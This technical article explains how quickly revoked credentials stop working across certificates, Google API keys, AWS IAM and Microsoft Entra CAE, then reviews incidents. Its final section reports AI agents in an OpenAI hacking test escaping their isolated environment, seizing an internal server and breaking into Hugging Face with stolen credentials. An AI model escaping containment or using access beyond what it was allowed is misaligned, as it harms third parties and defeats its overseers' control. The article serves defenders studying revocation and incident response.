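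| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Maximum age of the domain check |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

The last column matters because a CA may reuse an old domain check when it issues a new certificate. At present, someone who loses a domain the day after a check could obtain a new certificate 199 days later and use it for another 200, unless the CA learned of the loss and revoked the certificate. From 2029, this combined period falls from about 400 days to 57. Short-lived agent tokens have the same weakness if the issuer keeps renewing them without checking whether the agent should still have access.

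Let's Encrypt is moving ahead of this schedule. Its default certificate lifetime, still 90 days, will drop to 64 days on 10 February 2027, and the last 90-day certificates will expire that May (Markovic, 2026, *Let's Encrypt TLS certificate lifetimes to drop from 90 to 64 days*). The maximum will be 45 days by February 2028, according to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*.

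Expiry can replace mass revocation. Google announced on 3 December 2026 that, from 15 March 2027, Chrome will reject any website certificate that depends on a CA key of a widely used type called P-256. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, estimates that about a quarter of unexpired certificates are affected and expects nearly all of them to expire before the deadline. Most sites will get a suitable replacement at a routine renewal, so the change should cause much less trouble than DigiCert's, even though it is far larger. But it takes more than three months, which is acceptable only if the old keys stay safe until then. Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate*, quotes a British official who saw "no immediate threat" in the undisclosed discovery behind recent warnings about cryptography.

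### Certificates for software services

Certificate lifetimes can be much shorter inside a company, because the same organization runs the issuer, the verifiers and the renewal software. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard that gives each running piece of software, or workload, its own identity and a short-lived certificate or token to prove it. An AI agent can be a workload. In SPIRE, the most widely used implementation of SPIFFE, certificates last one hour by default and tokens last five minutes.

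A helper program on each machine examines the process that asks for a credential, for instance by checking which user account or container it runs in. If the process matches an entry that the operator has registered, the helper supplies a certificate and replaces it about halfway through its life. To revoke access, the operator deletes the entry, which stops the renewals. With the one-hour default, the agent's last certificate has between 30 and 60 minutes left at that point. Nobody has to read an email or install a certificate by hand, which removes the main cause of DigiCert's delay.

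Software can still do a lot in an hour. A connection can also outlast its certificate, because services normally check the certificate only when the connection opens. To prevent this, the service has to close the connection or check again.

The helper also checks only which program is running, so a hijacked refund agent gets a new certificate every half hour until the operator deletes its entry.

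## Deleted cloud keys that kept working

An API key is a string that a program sends with each request to an online service. Certificates and access tokens expire even if nobody revokes them, but an API key normally works until its owner deletes it. Many AI agents depend on these keys. Yankulin notes in *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys* that people run agents on keys they supply themselves, which are tied to a paid account. If such a key is stolen, its owner has to rely on deletion. In May 2026, the security company Aikido reported that a deleted Google API key could keep working for almost 23 minutes.

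Google's standard API keys began as a way to identify which project to bill. Web developers put them in the public code of their pages, for example to display a map. As Google Cloud's *Manage API keys* explains, a standard key does not identify the caller, so Google's permission system can't check whether the caller is authorized. Anyone who has the key can use it, within any restrictions the owner has set.

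This mattered more once the same keys could be used to access Gemini, Google's AI model. If a customer turned on Gemini in an existing project, the project's old keys could gain access to it without warning. Truffle Security found 2,863 working keys of this kind on the public internet, according to The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026). An attacker with such a key could read uploaded files and cached data, and run up charges. One Reddit user reported a bill of $82,314 for 11 and 12 February 2026, on an account that normally cost $180 a month.

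### Ten trials

Leon's *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* describes how the Aikido team measured the delay. In each trial, the team created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second with it until none had succeeded for several minutes. The team ran ten trials over two days from a home internet connection on the US East Coast, and checked again a few weeks later to rule out a temporary network fault. The last accepted request came just under 8 minutes after deletion in the shortest trial and just under 23 minutes after in the longest, with a median of about 16 minutes.

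Access did not fade steadily during that time. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another.

The likely explanation is eventual consistency, a design in which copies of data may differ for a while after a change before they match again. Many Google servers check keys, and a deletion reaches them at different times. Google's network routes each request to one of these servers, so a deleted key may fail on one request and work on the next. The success rate roughly reflects the share of traffic going to servers that the deletion has not yet reached.

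An attacker can retry a refused request. If each request has a 5% chance of succeeding, it takes 20 attempts on average to get one through, or five seconds at four requests a second. If half of all requests succeed over a 16-minute window, an attacker sending them at the same rate gets about 1,900 through.

The team then repeated the test from machines in three Google Cloud regions, on the US East Coast, in western Europe and in Southeast Asia. It ran five trials, each time deleting one key and using it from all three regions at once. In the first minute of the first trial, 82% of requests from the US machine succeeded, 60% of those from Europe and 32% of those from Asia. Over the whole window, the median success rate was 22% from Asia and about 49% from both the US and Europe.

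The machine in Asia was refused most often, though the machines farthest from the US might be expected to lose access last. Leon can't explain this from outside Google, because a machine in Singapore does not necessarily send its requests to servers in Singapore. An owner who tests a deleted key from only one location could therefore get a misleading result.

### The worst case is unknown

The longest delay in the ten trials was 23 minutes. If conditions stayed the same, an eleventh trial would have a one in eleven chance of exceeding that.

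The request rate also limited what the team could detect. If one request in a thousand still reached a server that accepted the key, a tester sending four requests a second would see a success about every four minutes on average, and could easily stop testing before the next one. Leon kept the rate low out of consideration for Google's systems and notes that an attacker has no reason to do so.

Leon advises owners to treat deletion as a 30-minute operation. That is a sensible figure for planning, but it is based on ten observations plus a seven-minute margin, and Google does not guarantee it.

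### Seconds for one key, minutes for another

The team also tested two other kinds of Google credential: the key to a service account, which is an account for software instead of a person, and a newer type of API key made for Gemini. For comparison, Leon cites an earlier finding by the researcher Eduard Agavriloae about access keys at Amazon Web Services (AWS).

| Credential | Time for deletion to take effect |
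|---|---|
| AWS access key | About 4 seconds |
| Google service account key | About 5 seconds |
| Newer Gemini API key | About 1 minute |
| Standard Google API key | 8 to 23 minutes, median about 16 |

Distance can't explain these differences, because even five seconds is about fifty times as long as a signal takes to travel halfway round the world. The median delay for standard keys is nearly 200 times the figure for service account keys, although the same company runs both worldwide.

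Most of the delay must therefore come from how Google built the system for standard keys. The team saw the same behaviour with keys for Maps and for BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, so the delay depends on the type of key, not what it opens. Servers that store each key's status for a long time would produce this pattern. That design would have been reasonable when a key mainly showed whom to bill for a map, but much worse once the same key could open private files.

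The comparison is rougher than it looks in the table. Leon does not report how many trials were run for the two faster Google credentials. Also, software normally exchanges a service account key for an access token that lasts up to an hour, and deleting the key does not cancel tokens already issued. A thief who made the exchange just before the deletion could keep access for longer than with a standard API key.

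### From "won't fix" to top priority

Google initially closed Aikido's report as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and said the delay was working as intended, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). Leon understood that Google considered propagation delay a known property of the system, not a security issue.

Google had some grounds for its position. It states publicly that its permission system is eventually consistent, a design that keeps services fast on a global scale. Checking every map request against one central record would also have risked outages like Google Cloud's in June 2025. Google warns in its Cloud instructions that restoring a deleted key, which owners can do for 30 days, may take a few minutes to take effect everywhere.

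Leon replies that Google promised customers something different. Its dialog for deleting a key said, "Once deleted, it can no longer be used to make API requests." Google did not specifically document the delay for API keys, so an owner reading the dialog had no reason to keep watching for misuse. Leon also argues that the problem is solvable because Google already revokes some of its other credentials faster.

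The complaint about the dialog is hard to rebut, since Google could have corrected the wording without changing any servers. It is less clear whether a quick technical fix was feasible. Standard keys are embedded in a vast number of websites and apps. The Hacker News reports that the security company Quokka found more than 35,000 different keys in a scan of 250,000 Android apps. If servers checked the status of all these keys more often, the load on Google's central records could rise steeply.

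By 22 May 2026, Google had reopened the report and classed it as P0, its highest priority. Enterprise DNA noted that Google had given no date for a fix, and Google does not appear to have announced one since.

However, Google has been replacing the keys themselves. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) reports that Gemini began rejecting unrestricted standard keys on 19 June. According to Google's documentation, Gemini would reject the remaining standard keys in September 2026. Their replacements, called auth keys, are tied to a service account and by default work only with Gemini.

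Google made this change because old map keys could be used to access Gemini, not because deleted keys kept working. The change should still shorten the delay for Gemini users if auth keys are the newer type that Aikido found kept working for about a minute after deletion. It doesn't affect standard keys for other services, such as Maps and BigQuery.

Google also promises to block auth keys quickly when its own systems detect a leak. That could save more time than faster deletion, because no person has to notice the leak and decide what to do. But Google has to find the key first. A scanner may detect a key in public code, but is much less likely to detect one that an attacker has extracted from an agent by prompt injection.

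*This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes an open standard under which every leaked credential would be "dead, or dying" within sixty seconds of being found. A key that takes a minute to delete would use up all of that time, leaving none for anyone to make a decision. However, "dying" is vague enough that a standard Google key arguably qualifies for the full 23 minutes.

### No signal that a key is dead

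Google's console stops showing a key after its owner deletes it. The owner gets no notice when the last server stops accepting the key and, Leon says, cannot speed the process up.

The console's graph of requests by credential includes those accepted from a deleted key that still works, so the owner may be able to see a thief using it. Rejected requests are less informative, because Google groups those from all deleted keys under the label "apikey:UNKNOWN". When the Aikido team tried a key it had deleted days earlier, its requests appeared in the same group. From that line, an investigator can't tell a thief's failed attempts from those of an old program that somebody forgot to update.

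Yankulin explains how to use a key's ID to count the requests made with it. A high count after deletion is a clear warning, but a count of zero is weak evidence that the key has stopped working, since the thief may have paused.

The owner could also test the deleted key by sending requests with it, as Aikido did. One refusal shows only that one server has stopped accepting the key. If 5% of requests were still getting through at random, 60 refusals in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. To rule out a success rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence, the owner would need about 3,000 refusals in a row, which would take more than twelve minutes at four requests a second. These requests might also never reach the servers that a thief in another region is using. Google is far better placed to check because it can find out directly from the servers whether they have received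 the deletion and begun to enforce it.

This uncertainty affects safeguards that rely on deletion. Google's tutorial *API Key Management and Security* teaches customers to set up software that automatically deletes a key when its use looks abnormal. This is still worthwhile for limiting runaway charges. If the $82,314 bill built up evenly over 48 hours, another 23 minutes would have added about $660, so an alarm in the first hour would have prevented nearly all of the loss. However, 23 minutes may be enough time to copy all of a customer's private files.

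The delay also affects operators who create a new key for each task and delete it afterwards, which would otherwise be a good way to limit what an agent can do. Leon points out that a provider issuing standard Google keys this way has to wait 23 minutes after each deletion before assuming the key no longer works. An agent that runs for two minutes could leave behind a key that works for ten times as long.

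Google's checklist for leaked keys adds a delay before deletion. Customers are supposed to create a new key, update their software and confirm that the new key works before they disable the old one. This keeps the application running, but the thief has access throughout. The delay matters little for customers who can replace a key in a minute, but those who need a day, as many of DigiCert's customers did with their certificates, have to choose between an outage and leaving the thief with access.

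### When a few seconds are too long

AWS is more open about the delay in its permission system, IAM (Identity and Access Management). *Troubleshoot IAM* describes the system as eventually consistent and attributes the delay in part to sending data between servers and regions, and to cached copies that have not yet expired. AWS tells customers to design for this and to verify that a change has spread before production work depends on it, but the guidance gives no maximum delay.

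A delay in spreading a change is much less of a problem when a customer grants access than when they withdraw it. If an out-of-date server rejects a program that was just granted access, the program can retry until another server accepts it. An attacker whose access was just revoked can also keep retrying until an out-of-date server accepts the request.

The delay can also be longer than four seconds. In December 2023, AWS investigated unusually slow propagation of IAM changes. In its notices, reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in AWS* (2023), AWS said that new and recently changed credentials and permissions were affected but that existing ones worked normally. Most customers were better off with that kind of failure, but a stolen key revoked that day could have kept working for much longer than usual.

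Even a few seconds can matter if the compromised identity can change permissions. AWS has fixed part of this problem. For the rest, Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* recommends that defenders restrict the compromised account with a service control policy, a rule that a company sets for its whole AWS organization or for particular accounts within it. An identity inside a restricted account cannot remove the rule, even with full administrator rights there. The rule may also not take effect immediately, but the attacker can't undo it in the meantime.

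Sonrai, which sells a product that relies on these policies, acknowledges two limits. The policies are available only to customers who use AWS Organizations, the service for managing several accounts together, and they don't apply to the management account, so an operator should keep AI agents out of that account. Few agents need the power to change permissions, and withholding it removes the main reason four seconds would be too long.

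## Microsoft's continuous access evaluation: measured delays and gaps

Google's servers all eventually receive a key's deletion, but a verifier may never receive the revocation of a self-contained access token. Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, issues tokens of this kind, which normally last 60 to 90 minutes. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)*, by the German security company ERNW, describes an administrator who suspects an attack, disables a user's account and revokes the user's refresh tokens. The attacker can't get another access token, but can keep using the current one for up to 90 minutes. Microsoft built continuous access evaluation (CAE) to close this gap.

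### Revocation, introspection and event push

The standard OAuth revocation request, RFC 7009, does not close this gap. ERNW points out that the request goes only to the issuer, so services that check self-contained tokens themselves keep accepting them. Token introspection (RFC 7662) would close the gap if verifiers queried the issuer on every call, as the verifier in Frankfurt did. Entra ID supports neither standard. According to ERNW, Microsoft's view is that an extra round trip on every call adds too much overhead and doesn't scale. A draft proposal for a list of revoked tokens, which verifiers could download like a CRL, has expired.

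With event push, the issuer notifies the verifiers when something changes. The Shared Signals Framework, developed at the OpenID Foundation, is a common way for one system to subscribe to security events from another. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) builds on it and defines events that affect open sessions, such as a changed password. A verifier that receives these events can check each token against them without calling the issuer.

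Microsoft took part in this work but announced its own version before the work was finished, promising to adopt the common standard once it was ratified (Weinert, 2020, *Moving towards real time policy and security enforcement*). CAE became generally available in January 2022. ERNW reports that other companies still have no public interface for receiving Entra's events in their own services, so in practice CAE mainly protects Microsoft's services.

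### From the order to the refusal

Suppose the retailer's agent reads customers' emails in Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service, through a staff member's account. Microsoft describes what happens when an administrator revokes that account's sessions:

1. Beforehand, the agent's software asked Entra for an access token and declared that it could handle a refusal before the token expired.
2. The administrator revokes the account's refresh tokens. Entra sends a revocation event to Exchange, which subscribes to such events.
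3. The agent presents its access token. Exchange validates the token and also checks for a revocation event for that account.
4. Exchange refuses the request and returns a "claim challenge", a message that tells the software to get a new token.
5. The software bypasses its stored token and sends the challenge to Entra with its refresh token. Entra reassesses the account and asks the user to sign in again.

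One error message ERNW received mentions a token issued before a "revocation timestamp". This suggests that the service stores a single time for each account and rejects every token issued earlier. If so, one event cancels all the account's older tokens, including any stolen without anyone noticing.

Entra sends these events when an administrator deletes or disables an account, resets its password or revokes its refresh tokens. It also sends them when users change their own passwords, when someone turns on multifactor authentication for an account, and when Microsoft's monitoring rates an account as high risk. Microsoft aims for a near real-time response but warns that an event may take up to 15 minutes to spread. Weinert gave the same figure in 2020. The figure describes the delay customers might observe and is not a guarantee.

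Services can enforce rules about network location immediately because they keep copies of a customer's rules and compare them with the address each request comes from. If a thief uses a stolen token outside the permitted network, the service can refuse it without waiting for an event from Entra. By default, however, Entra makes an exception for companies whose traffic leaves through several addresses. If the login request reaches Entra from a permitted address, Entra issues a one-hour token that suspends the service's location check. A strict setting removes this exception.

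The copied rules can be slow to change. Microsoft warns that a new access policy or a change in group membership may not take effect for up to a day, although some policy updates now take two hours. An operator who removes a hijacked account from a privileged group could therefore wait a day for the removal to take effect. Microsoft advises revoking the user's sessions if the change has to apply immediately.

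Restoring access after a false alarm also takes time. If an administrator disables an account and then re-enables it, SharePoint (Microsoft's document service) and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognize that the account is active, and Exchange takes 35 to 40.

### From one hour to 28

Before CAE, Microsoft tried shortening token lifetimes, an approach it calls a "blunt object". It found that this made applications less reliable and more annoying to use without eliminating the risk. Microsoft gives no figures, but the finding makes sense because each renewal is another request that can fail, and a thief can still use a stolen token until it expires.

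After adding event push, Microsoft made tokens last longer. Weinert announced 24-hour lifetimes for CAE sessions, and the limit is now 28 hours. Microsoft argues that longer lifetimes make applications more stable without weakening security, because events and policy checks now trigger revocation. Its software library also renews these tokens early, which Microsoft says makes applications more resilient. An application with many hours left on its token should be able to keep working through a short Entra outage.

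### What ERNW measured

ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), a white paper by Niklas Kerner, tested how quickly CAE takes effect at four services, including Microsoft Graph, a common interface to the data in many Microsoft products. Kerner obtained a CAE token for a test user and ran a script that sent a request with it every 10 seconds. He then triggered an event by hand and measured the time until the first refusal. He did this three times for each of eight events at each service. The table gives the shortest and longest of the three results in minutes and seconds.

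| Event | SharePoint | Teams | Graph | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account deleted | 0:10–0:30 | 0:20–1:30 | 0:10–0:20 | 0:40–1:30 |
| Account disabled | 0:10–0:30 | 0:20 | 0:20–2:00 | 1:50–5:10 |
| Password changed by user | 0:20–0:30 | 0:10–0:30 | 0:20–5:00 | 1:10–5:00 |
| Password reset by administrator | 0:30–0:40 | 0:20–1:30 | 1:20–4:50 | 4:10–5:10 |
| Multifactor authentication enabled | 0:30–0:40 | 0:20–2:00 | 0:40–5:00 | 4:50–5:10 |
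| Refresh tokens revoked | 0:20–0:30 | 0:10–0:20 | 0:50–5:00 | 2:50–5:00 |
| High user risk | 2:20–3:30 | 2:10–2:40 | 2:40–5:00 | 2:50–5:20 |
| Use outside permitted network | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |

SharePoint and Teams mostly refused the token within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange usually took about five minutes, and Graph varied most, taking from 20 seconds to five minutes for the same event. The longest delay was 5 minutes 20 seconds, well within Microsoft's 15-minute limit.

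Three measurements, each accurate only to about 10 seconds, suggest that Exchange is slower than SharePoint but cannot establish a worst case. ERNW calls the results directional. They may also understate the delay, because the script stopped at the first refusal. Kerner found that a service sometimes accepted more requests after refusing one, probably because its servers did not all update at once. The Aikido team's tests of Google keys avoided this problem by continuing until no request had succeeded for several minutes.

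Exchange and Graph repeatedly showed delays of almost exactly five minutes, which ERNW attributes to some systematic internal process. These services may reuse each decision for five minutes. If so, the script's first request would have stored an "accept" decision just before Kerner triggered the event, and the service would have kept using it for nearly the full five minutes. Nobody outside Microsoft can confirm this, because customers cannot see the messages between Entra and its services.

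The delay depended heavily on the command used. Revoking a user's refresh tokens, the obvious response to a theft, took five minutes to take effect in two of three tests at both Graph and Exchange. Deleting the account took no more than 20 seconds at Graph and 90 seconds at Exchange. In earlier tests on Graph by Fabian Bader, which ERNW summarizes, deleting or disabling an account sometimes stopped even tokens without CAE, so Graph may also have another way of checking an account's status.

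Two of the triggers are less dependable than they look. Turning on multifactor authentication ends access only if the administrator uses an older setting for individual users. The method Microsoft now recommends does not send the event. And when a test user already had a high risk rating, a new high-risk detection had not revoked access after 20 minutes. A company that forgets to clear the rating after one incident may find that this trigger fails in the next. (Microsoft's documentation also states that SharePoint does not support risk events, but SharePoint refused the token in all three of Kerner's risk tests, so the documentation may be out of date.)

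### Services and programs without CAE

Kerner also requested tokens for 780 Microsoft services to find out how many support CAE. Entra encrypted 40 of the tokens, so Kerner could not inspect them. Of the other 740, only 33 (about 4.5%) carried the marker that indicates support.

That percentage weights an obscure internal service the same as Exchange, so it doesn't show how much of a company's activity CAE covers. Knowing which services are missing is more useful. ERNW found no sign of support in Azure Resource Manager, which controls a customer's cloud machines, or in Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and keys. A compromised agent with access to either could do serious damage before its token expired.

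Microsoft is extending continuous access evaluation to more services. Wong (2025), in *Real-Time Security with Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) comes to Azure DevOps*, announced support for Azure DevOps, Microsoft's software development service. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* reports that Power Platform, a set of tools for building business applications, followed in August 2026.

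Even at a service that supports CAE, the program requesting a token determines whether it gets a CAE token or an ordinary one. Kerner found Microsoft's own administration pages using ordinary tokens for Graph. The option probably exists because older programs would break if a service refused a token that had not expired. But a thief with a stolen refresh token can also avoid CAE by requesting ordinary access tokens, and the last one obtained before the revocation order will work for up to 90 minutes. Microsoft's Token Protection, which ties refresh tokens to a particular device, makes this harder, although ERNW found ways to bypass its recommended configuration.

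### Software identities

All of Kerner's timings are for a user account. Many AI agents have their own identity, which CAE protects less well. Entra represents an application within a company's directory as a service principal. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, CAE supports service principals only for requests to Graph, so it does not cover an agent that reads mail through Exchange's own interface. CAE revokes access only when somebody disables or deletes the service principal, or when Microsoft's monitoring rates it high risk. As with users, the application has to ask for CAE tokens.

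CAE does not support managed identities, which are service principals whose credentials Microsoft's cloud handles automatically. They are otherwise a sensible choice for an agent, because the developer has no password or key to store or leak. But an attacker can still copy an access token, and CAE cannot revoke it before it expires.

Microsoft published new guidance on service principals on 26 August 2026. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* explains that an administrator can run a command that marks an application as compromised, which raises its risk rating and causes Entra to revoke its access. A separate policy can then block it from signing in again. Microsoft promised "instant revocation" in its title, but Collab365 Spaces' *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) describes a delay of minutes. It adds that the feature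 is for applications registered to a single organization, and that blocking high-risk ones requires an extra licence. It recommends disabling and restoring a harmless application as a test before relying on the procedure in an incident.

In *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals*, Michev (2024) describes deleting the service principal of Graph Explorer, a Microsoft tool for sending requests to Graph. A token issued before the deletion kept working for up to 24 hours after it was issued, although the documentation listed deletion as an event that should revoke it.

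Graph Explorer acts for a signed-in user, so the token represented the user, not the application. This may be why deleting the application had no effect, though Michev could not confirm it. The only reliable remedy Michev could suggest was revoking the sessions of every user who might have used the application. The experiment predates the August 2026 guidance, so it is weak evidence of how an application acting as itself would behave today. But many agents act for users, and the problem may well remain for them.

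### Entra's identities for agents

Microsoft now offers identities for AI agents. According to Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities*, an agent can act on behalf of a signed-in user, use its own identity, or have its own user account with a mailbox and access to chat. Conditional Access, Entra's policy engine, checks the relevant policies at every token request. If the agent is acting for a user, Entra applies that user's policies, so a rule that blocks the agent's own identity does not stop it. An agent that uses an API key bypasses Entra.

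An operator who finds a hijacked agent can disable its identity. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* states that this prevents the agent from receiving tokens, but does not address tokens it already has. For ordinary applications, Microsoft's *Deactivate an app registration* states that existing access tokens remain valid until they expire. Agent identities are a type of service principal, so CAE might cut off their access to Graph sooner, but Microsoft has not clearly documented this. An automated log of changes to the documentation, *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, shows no addition on the subject. Until Microsoft clarifies this or the operator tests it, it is safest to assume that a disabled agent can keep working until its last token expires.

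Disabling a single agent may not be enough. Microsoft explains that each agent comes from a blueprint, a template that also holds the credentials for obtaining the agent's tokens. A thief with those credentials could obtain tokens for other agents made from the same blueprint, so the operator would have to disable the blueprint, which could stop all of them. An agent's sponsor, the employee responsible for it, can disable the agent but needs an owner or administrator to turn it back on, according to *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026).

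Automatic detection was still slow in March 2026, when Microsoft's *Conditional Access (CA)* (2026), a set of notes for a research prototype, listed every risk detection for agents as "offline", meaning that the analysis runs after the activity rather than while a request is waiting. The prototype places a checkpoint in front of each service, where an administrator's block takes effect within 30 to 60 seconds, even for existing sessions. That figure is for the prototype, not for Entra, but it suggests that operators who control their own gateways could block access sooner than if they waited for tokens to expire.

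### Long-lived tokens with push, or short-lived tokens without

ERNW calls it contradictory for a feature against token theft to make tokens last longer. If CAE receives no event that triggers revocation, a thief can use a stolen token for up to 28 hours instead of 90 minutes. This can happen when nobody notices the theft. It may also happen when a role is removed, since role removal is not among the listed events, but ERNW did not test this.

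Only 33 of 740 services support CAE, but that gap matters less than it seems to, because Entra gives the longer token lifetime only to sessions that use CAE. Services without it still get tokens that last 60 to 90 minutes. Kerner received long-lived tokens for only seven of the 33 services. These included Exchange and Graph, the two slowest services in his timing tests, whose tokens lasted about 24 hours. SharePoint was among the fastest, and its token lasted only 80 minutes.

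Long-lived tokens reduce the average revocation delay only if push events arrive reliably, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose push takes five minutes when it works, and the order to revoke comes at a random point in a token's life. A one-hour token without push has 30 minutes left on average, and a 28-hour token has 14 hours. The 28-hour token would have a shorter average delay if push always worked, but a longer one if push failed in more than about 3% of cases. Its worst-case delay would be 28 hours, compared with one hour for the short-lived token.

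Very short token lifetimes can end access as quickly as push does, without any revocation events. A five-minute token, like the one Subramanian and Sengupta suggest, would stop working about as quickly as Kerner's tokens did at Exchange. But the agent would need at least 12 new tokens an hour for each service it used, and an Entra outage longer than five minutes would stop it completely.

For user accounts, the best option is to combine push with ordinary token lifetimes. Bader found, and ERNW confirmed, that any limit on how long users can go without signing in again shortens the lifetime of CAE tokens to the usual 60 to 90 minutes. Push can still end access in minutes, and if it fails, the token expires within 90 minutes. Microsoft's experience with short lifetimes is a weak argument against this, since most applications already used one-hour tokens before CAE.

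Agents with their own identities may not have that option. As of March 2026, Microsoft listed sign-in frequency among the controls that did not apply to them. For ordinary service principals, the prototype notes describe CAE tokens that last 24 hours. A developer therefore has to choose between CAE tokens and ordinary ones. An administrator should be able to revoke a CAE token in minutes, but it may otherwise last a day. An ordinary token expires within 90 minutes, but no event is guaranteed to revoke it sooner.

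The choice between CAE tokens and ordinary short-lived ones depends on how the operator expects to discover a compromise. A hijacked agent can keep renewing its tokens until somebody orders the revocation, so short lifetimes don't stop it before then. Once the order is given, CAE's push notification cuts off access much faster than waiting for a token to expire. But if a thief has copied only an access token, a short lifetime limits the theft even if nobody detects it. CAE tokens are therefore the better choice for an operator who monitors an agent closely and has tested the disable command, while ordinary tokens are safer for an agent that nobody watches.

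## Three incidents: where the time went

ERNW's timings at Microsoft start from the moment Kerner triggered each event. In a real attack, someone must first notice the compromise and decide to revoke access. Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 show how long that can take. No published account gives both the time of the revocation order and the time of the last request accepted after it, so the revocation latency is unknown in all three. The available dates still set limits on how much harm a faster revocation could have prevented.

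### Salesloft Drift: twelve days from first use to revocation

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' other systems, including Google Workspace and Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens in a campaign that affected up to 700 Salesloft customers, according to CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations*.

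| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| March–June | Attackers have access to Salesloft's development platform |
| 8 August | First known theft of data from customers' Salesforce systems |
| 9 August | Attackers get into a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes |
| 18 August | Last known theft from Salesforce |
| 19–20 August | Salesloft confirms a breach and revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce |
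| 26 August | Google publicly warns of the theft |
| 28 August | Google confirms that tokens for Drift Email were also compromised |

Detection took 11 or 12 days from the first known use. Field Effect, a security company, says Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August, but Krebs on Security (2025) quotes a Salesloft notice of 20 August which says the company detected the problem that day. Field Effect and an advisory from ADGM, a financial centre in Abu Dhabi, both date the revocation to 20 August, so the decision took less than two days on either account. Neither gives an hour, so the revocation latency can't be calculated.

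The attackers had probably held the tokens for much longer. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that they were in the development platform between March and June and stole the tokens, but gives no exact date for the theft. If they had the tokens by the end of June, at least 39 days passed before the first known use.

Faster propagation would not have prevented any of the known theft from Salesforce, which ended two days before the revocation. Google's investigators said the theft continued until "at least" 18 August, so a faster revocation might have stopped some later activity. Detecting the attackers on their second day, however, could have cut the theft short by more than a week. Shorter-lived access tokens would not have helped much. *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the attackers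 also stole refresh tokens, so they could have kept renewing their access.

The first revocation also seems to have missed some of the stolen tokens. ADGM says it covered all Drift-related tokens, while Field Effect mentions only the connections to Salesforce. Field Effect's version fits later events better, because Google confirmed on 28 August that attackers had also compromised tokens for Drift Email. Wiz, a cloud security company, reports that Google revoked those tokens and disabled Drift's connection to Workspace. The tokens that attackers used on 9 August may therefore have worked for another 19 days, eight of them after the first revocation. Making the first revocation faster would not have disabled the tokens it missed.

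The attackers found credentials in the stolen data, including AWS access keys and passwords, and each customer had to find and replace its own. Salesloft's notice of 20 August only asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce and did not mention the stolen tokens. A customer who relied on public notices had no reason to search its records for exposed AWS keys until Google's warning six days later. AWS stops accepting a deleted key in about four seconds, so nearly all of this delay came from customers not knowing that they had keys to delete.

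Such an omission can leave attackers with access indefinitely. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* describes an attacker who used stolen Microsoft credentials in May 2026 to publish malicious software packages. The packages soon came down, but Microsoft apparently never replaced the credentials. About a month later, someone who seems to have been the same attacker used them again to compromise 73 of Microsoft's code repositories.

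### Hugging Face: agents that escaped from a test

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents broke into its production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an autonomous system that had run the whole intrusion, but the company did not yet know whose it was.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, according to its technical report. The agents escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them solve the test. An internal research model did most of this, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. To revoke the agents' access, OpenAI had to stop them and Hugging Face had to replace the credentials they had stolen.

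| Time (2026, UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI, but staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server and revokes their credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Agents find 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset |
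| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action by the agents at Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A new alert goes off at OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test |
| 20 July | The companies connect their two investigations |

Hugging Face has not said exactly when it detected the agents. Its statement of Thursday 16 July says "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. If so, it detected the agents more than 40 hours after they first accessed production data, and their last action came less than 17 hours after detection.

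Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during the attack. But the alerts had too low a priority, and nobody connected them in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later report. Most of the activity fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

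The last action came after the security team cut off network access, noze reports. Cutting off access was probably a better first step than revoking credentials one at a time, because the agents had taken many credentials and had a signing key that let them make new ones. Staff had to reconstruct about 17,600 actions to find out what the agents had taken. Hugging Face used AI to do this in hours instead of days, but only after commercial models refused to process the attack data and it switched to a model on its own machines.

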